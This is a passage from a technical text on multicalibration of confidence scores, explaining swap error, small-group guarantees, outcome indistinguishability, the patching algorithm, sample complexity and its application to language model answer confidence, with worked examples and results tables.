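The worst group may now differ for each score value. Suppose half of the claims have a score of 0.30 and half have 0.70, and the class contains two groups, long questions and questions with numbers in them. At each score, half of the questions are long, and half of the questions of each length contain numbers. At 0.30, the model gets 10% of long questions and 50% of short ones right, and numbers make no difference. At 0.70, it gets 50% of the questions with numbers and 90% of the others right, and length makes no difference. Each group has an error of 0.05 at one score and zero at the other. The ordinary multicalibration error is therefore 0.05, but the swap error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. With more groups and score values, the ratio of swap error to ordinary error can grow, up to the number of score values.

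The difference matters when deciding which scores are safe to use. A score is bad for a group if the average of g(x)(v − y) over the claims with that score is at least β in absolute value. Gopalan and colleagues show that if the ordinary error is α, then for any one group, at most a fraction α/β of claims have a score that is bad for that group. In the example, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, this fraction is one half. But 0.30 is bad for long questions and 0.70 is bad for questions with numbers, so neither score is safe for both groups. If the swap error is α, at most a fraction α/β of claims have a score that is bad for even one group.

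Theorists often treat the ordinary and swap versions as interchangeable. Casacuberta and colleagues call them essentially the same "up to polynomial changes in the error parameters". Rounding the scores to a grid of width δ converts the ordinary version to the swap version. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if the ordinary error was α, the rounded score has a swap error of at most 2√(α/δ) + δ. This bound is smallest when δ is the cube root of α, which makes it three times that cube root. An ordinary error of 0.001 then guarantees only that the swap error is at most 0.3, and guaranteeing 0.05 would take an ordinary error of about 0.000005. The bound is therefore of little use at the error levels anyone could measure for a language model. A more practical reason to treat the two versions alike is that the standard learning algorithms produce the swap version anyway.

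### How much error a small group may have

The averages in the formula run over all claims, so a small group has little effect on them. Detommaso and colleagues make this explicit in the version they use for language models, which squares the errors. Within a group g, take each member's score v and the accuracy q of the group members who have that score. Their condition is

average of (v − q)² over the group < α / P(g),

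where P(g) is the share of all claims that belong to the group. The right-hand side grows as the group shrinks.

Someone might choose this rule because it limits how much correcting any single group in the class could lower the Brier score. Replacing v with q for everyone in the group would lower the score by P(g) times the average on the left, and the condition keeps that product below α. By this measure, a large error in a tiny group can matter as much as a small error in a large group.

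The two versions give different guarantees to a user who belongs to the tiny group. The table shows the largest gap between score and accuracy that each version permits, if the gap is the same at every score. The tolerances are 0.01 for the absolute version and α = 0.001 for the squared version, so that both permit the same gap for a group with 10% of the claims.

| Group's share of claims | Absolute version | Squared version |
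|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | no limit | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | no limit | no limit |

With this α, if one question in 200 is in Bangla, the scores could be 44 points too high on every Bangla question and still pass. α alone doesn't show this, so a certificate should also give the size of the smallest group for which the guarantee limits the error at all.

Some loss of precision is unavoidable for small groups. In a sample of 10,000 claims, a group with a 0.1% share has about ten members, spread over several score values, which is too few to estimate accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead apply the same tolerance α to every group and allow the score to be wrong on up to a fraction α of the group's members. Their learning results assume that every group has at least some minimum share of the population. Their approach therefore either protects a group fully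 or leaves it out, rather than gradually reducing protection for smaller groups as the squared version does.

They also chose a tolerance that does not loosen for rarely used score values, so that a predictor cannot pass by scattering claims at random across many scores. Suppose the rule instead allowed an error of 0.01 for each combination of group and score value, measured as a share of all claims. A predictor could then ignore the claims altogether and assign each one a random score from a list of 100. Dwork, Kim and colleagues point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) that such a predictor would pass, because no combination would contain more than about 1% of the claims. Adding up the errors over score values, as in the formulas above, also rules out this predictor, since a hundred small errors make a large total, but it does not help with small groups.

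### Why the group class must have limits

Only an all-knowing predictor could be calibrated on every possible group. The claims a model gets wrong are one such group. None of them is correct, so calibration on this group requires a score of 0 for each claim. Likewise, calibration on the claims the model gets right requires a score of 1 for each.

When the score is calibrated overall, a fraction 1 − v of the claims with score v are wrong, and each of them adds v to the sum. This group's error is therefore the average of v(1 − v), which equals the Brier score of a calibrated score. For the capitals and citations, even the best scores based on the subject alone leave an error of 0.17.

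Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same problem as a dispute with an auditor. After the outcomes are known, the auditor produces a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed signs of their potential, or they may just have been lucky. The paper illustrates luck with forecasts for ten winter days, made a year ahead. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that its two sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's, but were given a much higher chance of rain. The complaint is unreasonable because nobody could have picked out those two days beforehand.

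Multicalibration requires calibration on every group that someone could identify efficiently from the available data, and on no others. Such groups are called computationally identifiable. The class consists of the rules that a procedure of limited complexity can compute. It might contain every combination of four attributes, such as a chemistry question, in Spanish, that contains a number and has a one-word answer. It might instead contain every small decision tree, which sorts claims by a short series of yes-or-no questions. Most sets of claims can be described only by listing their members, and these sets fall outside any such class.

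For language models, the rule can be a question that a model answers, such as "Does this question require arithmetic?" Detommaso and colleagues create some of their groups this way. The computation behind the answer is large, but it has a fixed size, and anyone with access to the same model can repeat it.

A richer class gives a stronger guarantee. The richest class Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider contains every group that an efficient computation can recognise. This class includes the group of a model's own errors only if some efficient computation can find them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that, for any class of sufficiently large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only moderately more complex than the rules in the class, however complicated the truth is.

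The rules' inputs matter as much as their complexity. If membership in the poorer community is the only attribute on record, no rule can pick out the members who would repay, and giving every member the community's average repayment rate satisfies multicalibration. Similarly, if the rules take only the question as input, a confidence score that ignores the answer can satisfy multicalibration.

Often a procedure can recognise some of a model's errors but not all of them. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study this case by trying to predict the penalty that each prediction will incur. A score of v comes with its own estimate of its Brier penalty, v(1 − v), which is the right average if v is the true probability. The difference between the actual penalty and this estimate is

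(y − v)² − v(1 − v) = (1 − 2v)(y − v).

If a second procedure can predict this difference, it has found claims on which y − v does not average to zero, which is a failure of multicalibration. For example, a score of 0.70 implies an expected penalty of 0.21, but the actual average is 0.13 on capitals and 0.29 on citations. A procedure that can tell the two subjects apart will predict the penalty better than the score does. The method cannot detect failures at a score of 0.50, because the penalty there is 0.25 whatever the outcome.

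Gollakota and colleagues prove that, in general, if a predictor's estimate of its own loss can be beaten, the predictor fails certain forms of multicalibration, and that the converse also holds. In their experiments, loss prediction tended to work better on predictors with larger multicalibration error. This gives a practical meaning to the group of a language model's own errors. If another model can flag likely mistakes better than the confidence score does, the score is not multicalibrated for a class that contains the other model's rule.

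### Real outcomes and simulated ones

Outcome indistinguishability is another way to say what a multicalibrated score achieves. Dwork and colleagues borrow the idea from cryptography, where a string of bits counts as random enough if no feasible computation can tell it from a truly random one. Applied to confidence scores, the comparison works as follows:

1. Draw a claim x at random and compute its score f(x).
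2. In the real version, attach the true label, correct or incorrect.
3. In the simulated version, ignore the truth and label the claim correct with probability f(x), as if by tossing a weighted coin.
4. Give the claim, the score and one of the two labels to a test, which is a procedure that outputs 0 or 1.

The score satisfies outcome indistinguishability with tolerance ε if, for every test in some class, the probability that the test outputs 1 differs by at most ε between the two versions.

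With the 0.70 scores, one simple test outputs 1 if the claim is a citation labeled "correct". It outputs 1 for 50 of the 200 claims in the real version and for an average of 70 in the simulated one. The probabilities of outputting 1 are therefore 0.25 and 0.35, and their difference of 0.10 equals the multicalibration error for citations.

The main step in proving the equivalence with multicalibration uses a simple test for each group g and score value v. The test outputs 1 when a claim is in g, has score v and is labeled "correct". In the real version, the probability of this is the share of claims that are in g and have score v, multiplied by their accuracy. In the simulated version, the same share is multiplied by v instead. The difference between the two probabilities is exactly one term of the multicalibration formula, so if no test of this kind can tell the versions apart, every term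 is small.

Conversely, any test defines a group for each score and label, made up of the claims on which the test outputs 1. Checking whether a claim belongs to a group takes no more work than running the test. The test's output differs between the two versions by at most the sum of the calibration errors on these groups, each weighted by the group's share of the claims at that score. If the score is multicalibrated on these groups, the test fails to tell the versions apart. Simple groups therefore correspond to simple tests in both directions.

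The tolerances carry over less well. Suppose the aim is multicalibration with a gap of at most 0.05 at every score common enough to count, with 20 possible scores and no group smaller than 10% of the claims. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires outcome indistinguishability with a tolerance of 0.0000125. Going from multicalibration to indistinguishability requires a tolerance only four times smaller than the target.

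The weaker conditions correspond to weaker tests. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show that perfect calibration means no test given only the score and the label can tell real labels from simulated ones. Multicalibration lets the test use group membership as well. Multiaccuracy corresponds to tests that receive the claim and the label but not the score. Dwork and colleagues also define two stronger levels, which ordinary multicalibration does not guarantee. One lets the test request scores for claims it chooses, and the other gives it the predictor's code.

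This view clarifies what a confidence of 0.90 means for a true claim such as "Springfield is the capital of Illinois". The simulation labels this claim "incorrect" one time in ten, and a test with a built-in list of the 50 state capitals would detect the false label. Such a list is a small program, so a rich class would contain the test, and a multicalibrated score would have to give claims about capitals a confidence near 0 or 1. If the class contains no such test, 0.90 can be an acceptable score. It reflects what the tests in the class can determine, so it is no use to someone who already knows the capital.

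Dwork and colleagues state that indistinguishability does not require the predicted probabilities to be close to the true ones. In their extreme case, half of the outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can do better than chance at guessing which are which. A score of 0.5 for every outcome is then the best anyone could feasibly compute, and it passes every efficient test, although it is off by 0.5 each time.

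They also consider requiring closeness directly, by giving the test the true probabilities in one version and the predicted ones in the other. When every outcome is already settled, the true probabilities are all 0s and 1s. Suppose a test receives an outcome y and a probability p, and outputs 1 with probability 1 − |y − p|. It always outputs 1 in the true version, so to pass with tolerance ε, the scores would have to be within ε of the outcomes on average. This one simple test would again require an all-knowing predictor, so the definition compares outcomes instead.

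A small tolerance can also add up over many claims. Dwork and colleagues show that, for tests that can request scores from the predictor, a tolerance of ε/m on single claims ensures a tolerance of ε on m claims drawn independently. A tolerance of 0.01 on single claims therefore gives only a weak bound of 0.5 for a test that examines 50 of them. The result also assumes independent draws, but the claims in one long answer are rarely independent, since a single misreading of the question can make them all wrong.

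Finally, two calibrated scores can disagree about the same claim. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecast can give a 60% chance of rain on a day when another gives 30%, because each forecast averages over a different set of days. Similarly, a score that is calibrated only overall can give a citation a confidence of 0.70 when a multicalibrated score gives it 0.50. Someone who sees only the 0.70 can't tell which kind of score produced it, or which groups that score covers.

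## How a multicalibrated score is learned

The usual way to get a multicalibrated score is to start from an existing score and repair it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the basic method along with the definition of multicalibration. The method finds a group whose scores are off, corrects them, and then repeats the search. Correcting one group can spoil the scores of another that overlaps it, but the process still ends because every correction lowers the Brier score.

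### The patching algorithm

The algorithm needs a group class, a tolerance τ, and claims with correctness labels.

1. Round every confidence score to a grid, such as 0.05, 0.10, 0.15.
2. For each group g and score value v, compute the share p of all claims that are in g and have score v, and the accuracy q of those claims. Their weighted bias is p·|v − q|.
3. Find the group and score value with the largest weighted bias. Stop if it is below τ.
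4. Otherwise, change the score of those claims from v to q, rounded to the grid, and return to step 2.

The original version differs slightly. It starts every score at 0.5, corrects any large bias it finds rather than the largest one, and skips combinations with too few claims to measure.

The algorithm produces a list of corrections in the order it made them. To score a new claim, a program starts with the original score and applies each correction in order, such as "if the claim is in group A and its current score is 0.70, change it to 0.60". Besides the score, the program only needs to know which groups the claim belongs to. The language model stays the same, so this is a post-hoc correction.

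To see why the algorithm stops, suppose step 4 moves a share p of all claims from v to their accuracy q. By the split of the Brier score into two parts, the average penalty on these claims was (v − q)² + q(1 − q) before the move and is q(1 − q) afterwards. No other claim changes, so the overall Brier score falls by

p(v − q)².

The algorithm makes a correction only when p|v − q| is at least τ. Since p is at most 1, each correction lowers the Brier score by at least τ². The score can't fall below zero, so if it starts at B, the algorithm makes at most B/τ² corrections. With B = 0.21 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 2,100. Rounding makes each drop slightly smaller, so the grid has to be fine enough that every correction still lowers the score.

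The tolerance τ applies to one score value at a time, whereas the multicalibration error adds up a group's biases over all its score values. With 20 values, a tolerance of 0.01 on each guarantees only that the total is at most 0.20. Correcting every score value in the worst group at once avoids this problem. If the group's biases add up to at least ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the joint correction lowers the Brier score by at least ε². With B = 0.21 and ε = 0.05, this version needs at most 84 rounds, or 112 if it rounds scores to a grid of width 0.05.

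The argument also shows that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if the groups include those defined by the old score's values, any large change multicalibration makes to the scores, measured in squared distance, brings them closer to the true probabilities by a similar amount.

### An example with two overlapping groups

Suppose the class contains group A, group B and the group of all claims. Equal numbers of claims are in neither A nor B, only in A, only in B, and in both. The accuracies of these four cells are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, respectively, and every claim starts with a score of 0.70.

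The overall accuracy is 0.70, so the scores are calibrated on average. Accuracy is only 0.60 within A and within B. The last column of the table gives the excess Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each cell's score and its accuracy. The rest of the Brier score, 0.19, would remain even if every cell had the right score.

| Correction | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Excess Brier score |
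|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0200 |
| A at 0.70 moves to 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0150 |
| All claims at 0.70 move to 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0100 |
| B at 0.80 moves to 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0075 |
| B at 0.60 moves to 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| All claims at 0.80 move to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
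| All claims at 0.60 move to 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first correction moves half of the claims by 0.10, so the Brier score falls by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. But it also makes the "A only" cell's score wrong, when it had been right. The claims still at 0.70 are now correct 80% of the time, so the scores are no longer calibrated overall. The proof guarantees only that the overall Brier score improves. The "A only" cell doesn't get its original score back until the last step.

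The algorithm scores the overlap of A and B correctly even though the overlap is not in the group class. After A's scores have moved, the claims in B with a score of 0.60 are exactly the claims in both groups. The current score reflects earlier corrections, and later corrections can use that information. This doesn't always work. In the earlier example with mathematics, history, English and Spanish, all four groups already had an accuracy of 70%, so the algorithm would stop at once and leave the score for every overlap 20 points off.

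A loose tolerance of τ = 0.03 would also end this example early, after two corrections, because the largest remaining weighted bias is 0.025. The scores at that point, 0.80 and 0.60, do not depend on membership in group B. Group B has a weighted bias of 0.025 at each score, so the multicalibration error is 0.05.

### Using the same data more than once

The proof assumes that step 2 gives the true accuracies. In practice, the algorithm estimates them from calibration data, so its corrections can fit noise. The usual statistical guarantees cover averages fixed in advance, but "B at 0.60" became worth checking only because of an earlier correction that depended on the data.

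Drawing fresh data for every round is safe but requires many labelled claims. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse the data and limit what the algorithm learns from it. The algorithm submits its current average score for a set of claims and receives either confirmation that the score is close enough or, if it is well off, a noisy estimate of the set's accuracy. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect an output. For a tolerance of 0.1 and groups with at least 10% of the claims, this reduces the number of labelled claims needed from about 10¹² to 10⁷, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

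A simpler safeguard is to split the data. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a general procedure that uses one part of the data to find possible corrections and a separate validation set to identify the worst violation and decide when to stop. The paper's simulations show a trade-off between reducing group errors and keeping prediction error low on new data, and stopping early controls this trade-off.

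### Searching a class too large to list

Each round consists of simple averages, apart from the search for a biased group. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, about 63 million groups can be defined by specifying the values of four of them. With 20 score values, each round has over a billion weighted biases to check. The class of all small decision trees is much larger still.

We can instead treat the search as a learning problem by labeling each claim that has score v with its residual, y − v. Among the 200 questions about capitals and citations, all scored 0.70, the residuals add up to +20 for the capitals and −20 for the citations. Finding a biased group therefore means finding a rule that predicts the residuals, and a learning algorithm may do this without trying every rule.

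If some rule in the class has a correlation above ρ with the labels, a weak agnostic learner only has to return a function h whose correlation with the labels is above a smaller threshold. The algorithm doesn't have to find the best rule. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the labels perfectly. The function h takes values between −1 and 1 and need not belong to the class.

Such an h is enough to make progress. Let β be the average of h(x)(y − f(x)), and replace the score f with f + βh. The Brier score changes by

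−2β² + β²·(average of h²) ≤ −β²,

because h² is never more than 1. Limiting the new scores to the range from 0 to 1 can only lower the Brier score further. Each successful search therefore still lowers the score by a minimum amount, and the process still ends.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that any method of learning multicalibrated scores can serve as a weak agnostic learner. If the labels in some group lean one way, a score multicalibrated for that group has to reflect this, so the score gives a rule that correlates with the labels. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some classes must grow as a power of the number of groups.

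In practice, people use fitting methods that often work but come with no such guarantee, such as ridge regression or decision trees fitted to the residuals. Ye and Li show that the fitting method determines which functions the final score is multicalibrated for, and that these can include many functions the method doesn't fit in a single round. But even if a tree-fitting program finds no bias, it may have missed a biased group.

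### How much data it takes

In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, Collina and colleagues (2026) established how many labelled claims are needed in the worst case. About ε⁻³ claims are necessary and sufficient for a multicalibration error of ε, provided the number of groups grows no faster than some power of 1/ε. Calibration alone takes about ε⁻² claims, because it is enough to estimate the overall accuracy and give every claim that score. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

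| Error ε | Calibration | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The last row matters for small groups, because an error of 0.01 doesn't limit the gap for a group with 1% of the claims. Limiting that gap to 10 points requires an error of 0.001, which takes about a billion labels in the worst case. Sampling extra claims from that group would require far fewer labels, but someone has to know beforehand that the group matters.

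The number of groups affects the amount of data needed much less than it affects the amount of computation. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, give the full rate for the data as log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³, where |G| is the number of groups. For the 63 million groups above and ε = 0.01, the first term adds only about 180,000 claims to the million from the second.

Learning takes fewer claims when the groups are few and fixed. A class of |G| groups divides the claims into at most 2^|G| cells, and estimating the accuracy of each cell takes about 2^|G|/ε² claims in total. At ε = 0.01, this is below the general rate for up to six groups. With ten groups there can be 1,024 cells, which would take about ten million claims.

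The proof that nobody can do better than ε⁻³ constructs a case in which a multicalibrated score must contain a lot of hidden information:

1. Take m equally common kinds of claim, with m roughly 1/ε. Their accuracies rise step by step from one kind to the next, and hidden bits shift the heights of the steps by about 1/m. The number of possible bit patterns is exponential in m, and any two of them differ in a constant fraction of places.
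2. Choose a small set of groups whose weighted sums approximate every split of the form "the first i kinds against the rest". Because the accuracies only rise, any given score is too high for all kinds up to some point and too low for all those after it. The groups can detect such errors, so a small multicalibration error forces the scores to be close to the true accuracies.
3. If the scores are close enough, only one bit pattern fits them, so the learner has in effect recovered all the hidden bits.
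4. Identifying the pattern takes an amount of information proportional to m. Two patterns differ so little that one labelled claim supplies only about 1/m² of information. By Fano's inequality, a standard bound on guessing from noisy data, the learner needs about m · m² = m³ claims.

At ε = 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors, this means the learner must estimate the accuracy of 100 kinds of claim to within about one percentage point. Each estimate takes about 10,000 examples, or about a million in total. This is a worst case, and data with simpler patterns may require far fewer.

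If an answer gets a grade instead of a yes-or-no label, and the model must predict both the average grade and the typical deviation from it, the number of examples needed rises from about ε⁻³ to about ε⁻⁴. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a similar argument and shows that predicting mean, variance and skewness together takes about ε⁻⁵ examples.

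A weaker condition takes less data to learn. Lu, Noarov and Roth show that calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires calibration overall and correct averages within groups, takes only about ε⁻⁵ᐟ² claims when there are few groups. At ε = 0.01 that is about 100,000 claims, a tenth of what multicalibration needs. But calibrated multiaccuracy has the weakness shown earlier, where scores of 0.60 and 0.80 meant the same thing for chemistry questions.

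### The same score for the same claim

The algorithm that Collina and colleagues used to reach ε⁻³ gives randomised scores. It updates its scoring rule as it goes through the data one claim at a time. The final predictor picks one of these rules at random each time someone asks for a score, so the same claim can get 0.60 on one request and 0.70 on the next.

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) explains why randomised methods tend to need less data. It describes learning as a game in which one player chooses scores and the other chooses groups on which the scores are wrong. In the patching algorithm, the second player finds the worst group in every round, which uses a lot of data. If both players adjust their choices gradually, each round needs less data, but the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds and not to the scores from any one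 round.

Calibration can fail if the random choice is made once for each claim and kept, which is an obvious remedy. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show this with two equally common claims, one always wrong and the other always right. A randomised predictor gives the wrong claim a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. It gives the right claim a score of 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. The claim is right in exactly a third of the cases scored 1/3 and two thirds of the cases scored 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If each claim has to keep one of these two scores, the best option is to give both the same score. Half of the claims with that score are then correct, so the calibration error is 1/6.

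Fixing the random choices causes no difficulty for rare claims, because the choices average out across many of them. For a very common claim, the learner can estimate the accuracy directly. But many claims fall in between. At ε = 0.01 and a million samples, fixing the random choice is safe only for claims that make up less than about one in a million of the total, while direct estimation works only for those above about one in a hundred.

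Noarov and Roth use confidence intervals to avoid randomised scores. They count how often each claim appears in part of the data and compute an interval for its accuracy, which is narrow for common claims and as wide as 0 to 1 for rare ones. The learning algorithm can only give a claim scores in or near its interval. The more common a claim is, the less its score can vary, so making the random choice once and keeping it does less harm. The resulting predictor always gives the same claim the same score and still needs only about ε⁻³ samples. Randomness is therefore unnecessary for multicalibration, but Lu, Noarov and Roth prove that for calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores can require more data than randomised ones.

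### The price of not listing the groups

These efficient methods go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for large classes. Okoroafor studies learners that can access the class only through an oracle for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The oracle receives claims with positive or negative weights and returns the rule in the class with the highest weighted total. This is equivalent to finding the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which existing software for fitting classifiers can often do, at least approximately.

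A group's error is the largest total that can be reached by giving its bias at each score value a plus or minus sign and adding the results. With 21 score values there are about two million sign patterns, and running a separate search for each would take far too long. Okoroafor instead uses 64 fixed patterns, at least one of which always captures 1/√21, or about 22%, of the error.

The resulting algorithm needs about d/ε³ labelled claims, where d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of claims that the rules in the class can sort into "in" and "out" in every possible way. Earlier methods that used an oracle had guarantees of ε⁻⁷ or worse. The new algorithm is still far from practical because it makes about d/ε⁶ calls to the oracle. With d = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 640 million calls for 80,000 claims, before constants and logarithms.

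A learner that can list the groups, or a representative selection of them, needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² labelled claims. For ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, that is about 100 million claims, compared with 10 billion with the oracle. Okoroafor proves that this gap is unavoidable when d is between roughly 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε, if the learner makes a reasonable number of calls to the oracle. The proof uses a case where a few rules that would reveal a hidden pattern are mixed in with exponentially many random ones. For any query the learner can make without already knowing the pattern, some random rule scores at least as well as the revealing ones, and the oracle returns that rule. The learner therefore has to work out the pattern from labelled claims.

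Swap multicalibration needs about d/ε³ claims, even with unlimited computation. For some classes, estimating a given predictor's error is computationally harder than learning a good predictor, which affects how an auditor can work.

### Multicalibration as a by-product of training

The patching algorithm runs after training, but it works by lowering the Brier score, and training often already minimises a similar loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for most network sizes, minimising the loss is enough to achieve multicalibration.

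Here the predictors are neural networks with n nodes, and the test functions are smaller networks with k nodes. A test function takes the claim and its score and returns a number between −1 and 1. If a test function has a correlation of β with the residuals, adding β times that function to the predictor lowers the Brier score by at least β², as before. The result is a neural network with only k + 2 more nodes than the original. So if the original was the best network of its size, a slightly larger network can improve on its Brier score by at least β².

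This can't happen at many sizes, because the lowest achievable Brier score never rises as networks grow and stays between 0 and 1. Adding k + 2 nodes can therefore lower it by more than α at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes. At every other size, β² is at most α, so the best network has a multicalibration error of at most √α for these test functions. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible loss, the bound becomes √(α + ε). The proof also works for the log loss that language models use.

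For test functions with 1,000 nodes and an error of 0.05, α is 0.0025 and up to 400,800 sizes may be exceptions. A size picked at random from a much larger range will probably avoid them. Adding a small penalty per node to the loss rules them out altogether, because training then leads to a size at which extra nodes would bring little improvement.

The predictor also has to belong to a family of functions that includes its corrected versions. Logistic models don't form such a family, since adding a correction to one generally gives a function that is no longer logistic. The logistic model with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall.

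Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training alone ensures fairness. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a network close to the best of its size, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a network. They note that language models usually see their training text only once, which brings them closer to the unlimited-data setting. Even so, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments on base models found regions of hidden miscalibration that a small network could detect. Those models had been trained to minimise loss on general text, not on the exam questions in the experiments, so the results don't contradict the theorem. But they show that a developer can't rely on the theorem instead of measuring and correcting the errors.

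## Multicalibrated scores for language model answers

Anyone who wants to multicalibrate a language model's scores must first create the groups, because questions arrive as plain text, without the columns for age, income and address that can define groups in a lender's records. The choice of groups matters because a correction can raise one claim's score of 0.70 and lower another's only if some group contains one claim and not the other. A program must also be able to assign a new claim to its groups before anyone knows whether the claim is correct.

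### Turning text into groups

One approach clusters questions by meaning. An embedding model turns each question into a long list of numbers, and questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Detommaso and colleagues compressed each list to 20 numbers and added the language model's confidence score. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points, and used each cloud as a group.

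Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used a similar method but clustered only the questions and answer options. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, this produced 39 clusters, with 38% of the questions in more than one. The clusters roughly followed the subjects. For example, one contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college ones.

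Clustering takes little compute and doesn't require a list of subjects. But clusters aren't defined in words, so an auditor needs the same embedding model and fitted mixture to check calibration on them.

Another approach is to have a model answer questions about each claim, such as "Is the following prompt ambiguous?" Detommaso and colleagues gave a language model questions from their datasets and asked it to propose overlapping categories. It proposed 23, including "basic arithmetic" and "common misconceptions", and a model then sorted the questions into them. These groups are easy to read and extend, but every new claim needs extra model calls, and the model can sort a question wrongly. The guarantee therefore covers the questions that the model labels as arithmetic, which may differ from those that really are.

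Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can also define groups. Fedorova and colleagues wrote ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats at least two answers as plausible, retracts an earlier claim, or checks a step by a second method. A separate model, Gemma4-31B, answered them from the reasoning alone, without the original question, the correct answer or the confidence score.

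Topic groups and reasoning groups serve different purposes. A company may need accurate scores on medical questions because wrong answers can hurt people. Nobody needs a guarantee specifically for answers whose reasoning includes a guess, but correcting that group may make the scores more accurate overall. Fedorova and colleagues call groups like the medical one "externally important" and groups that reveal errors the existing groups miss "internally important".

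Adding groups doesn't always help, as one of their examples shows. Three equally common kinds of claim, A, B and C, have accuracies of 100%, 0% and 60% and starting scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains A and B, the patching algorithm moves A to 1 and B to 0 and leaves C at 0.2. If there is also a group of all claims, the algorithm first moves A and C together from 0.2 to 0.8, their joint accuracy, because it always makes the most valuable correction first. All three kinds then have a score of 0.8, and the algorithm stops because the example's tolerance is very loose. The final average squared gap between score and accuracy is 0.05 with one group and 0.24 with two.

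Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they are internally important. The example shows that extra groups can also raise the score, so the only way to know whether a particular set is worth adding is to run an experiment.

### First results on question answering

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to multicalibrate language model scores. They used four models that are now several generations old (StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B) and six sets of questions. They fitted the corrections on 80% of each set and tested them on the rest.

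They found that the original patching algorithm overfits to noise in the calibration data because some of its corrections are based on very few claims. With ten claims and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 14 points, and the algorithm copies that error into the scores. They made three changes to prevent this.

The most important change was to use larger bins. The new version corrects the claims in a group with a score of at most 0.70, or at least 0.70, instead of only those with a score of exactly 0.70. The target stays the same if the aim is zero error. If the average error is zero for all scores up to 0.65 and for all scores up to 0.70, the average for scores between 0.65 and 0.70 must also be zero. Narrowing this range gives zero error at every score, as long as accuracy changes smoothly with the score.

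A larger bin contains a range of scores, and moving them all by the same amount may not suit all of them. The new version therefore fits a correction with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

new score = σ(a + b · log(v / (1 − v))).

Here v is the old score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, 0.50 stays the same, and 0.10 becomes 0.25.

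The last change was to stop the algorithm early, either when a correction no longer lowers the Brier score on separate validation data or when the next set of claims to correct is too small.

The table shows the Brier score averaged over the four models, with P(True) as the original score. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of all claims in the same score bin. Linear scaling applies the formula above to all claims at once. Neither method uses groups. The multiaccuracy method is a logistic regression that uses the original score and group membership.

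| Correction | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.261 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| Histogram binning | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| Linear scaling | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Multiaccuracy | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.205 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| Original patching | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
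| Modified patching | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |

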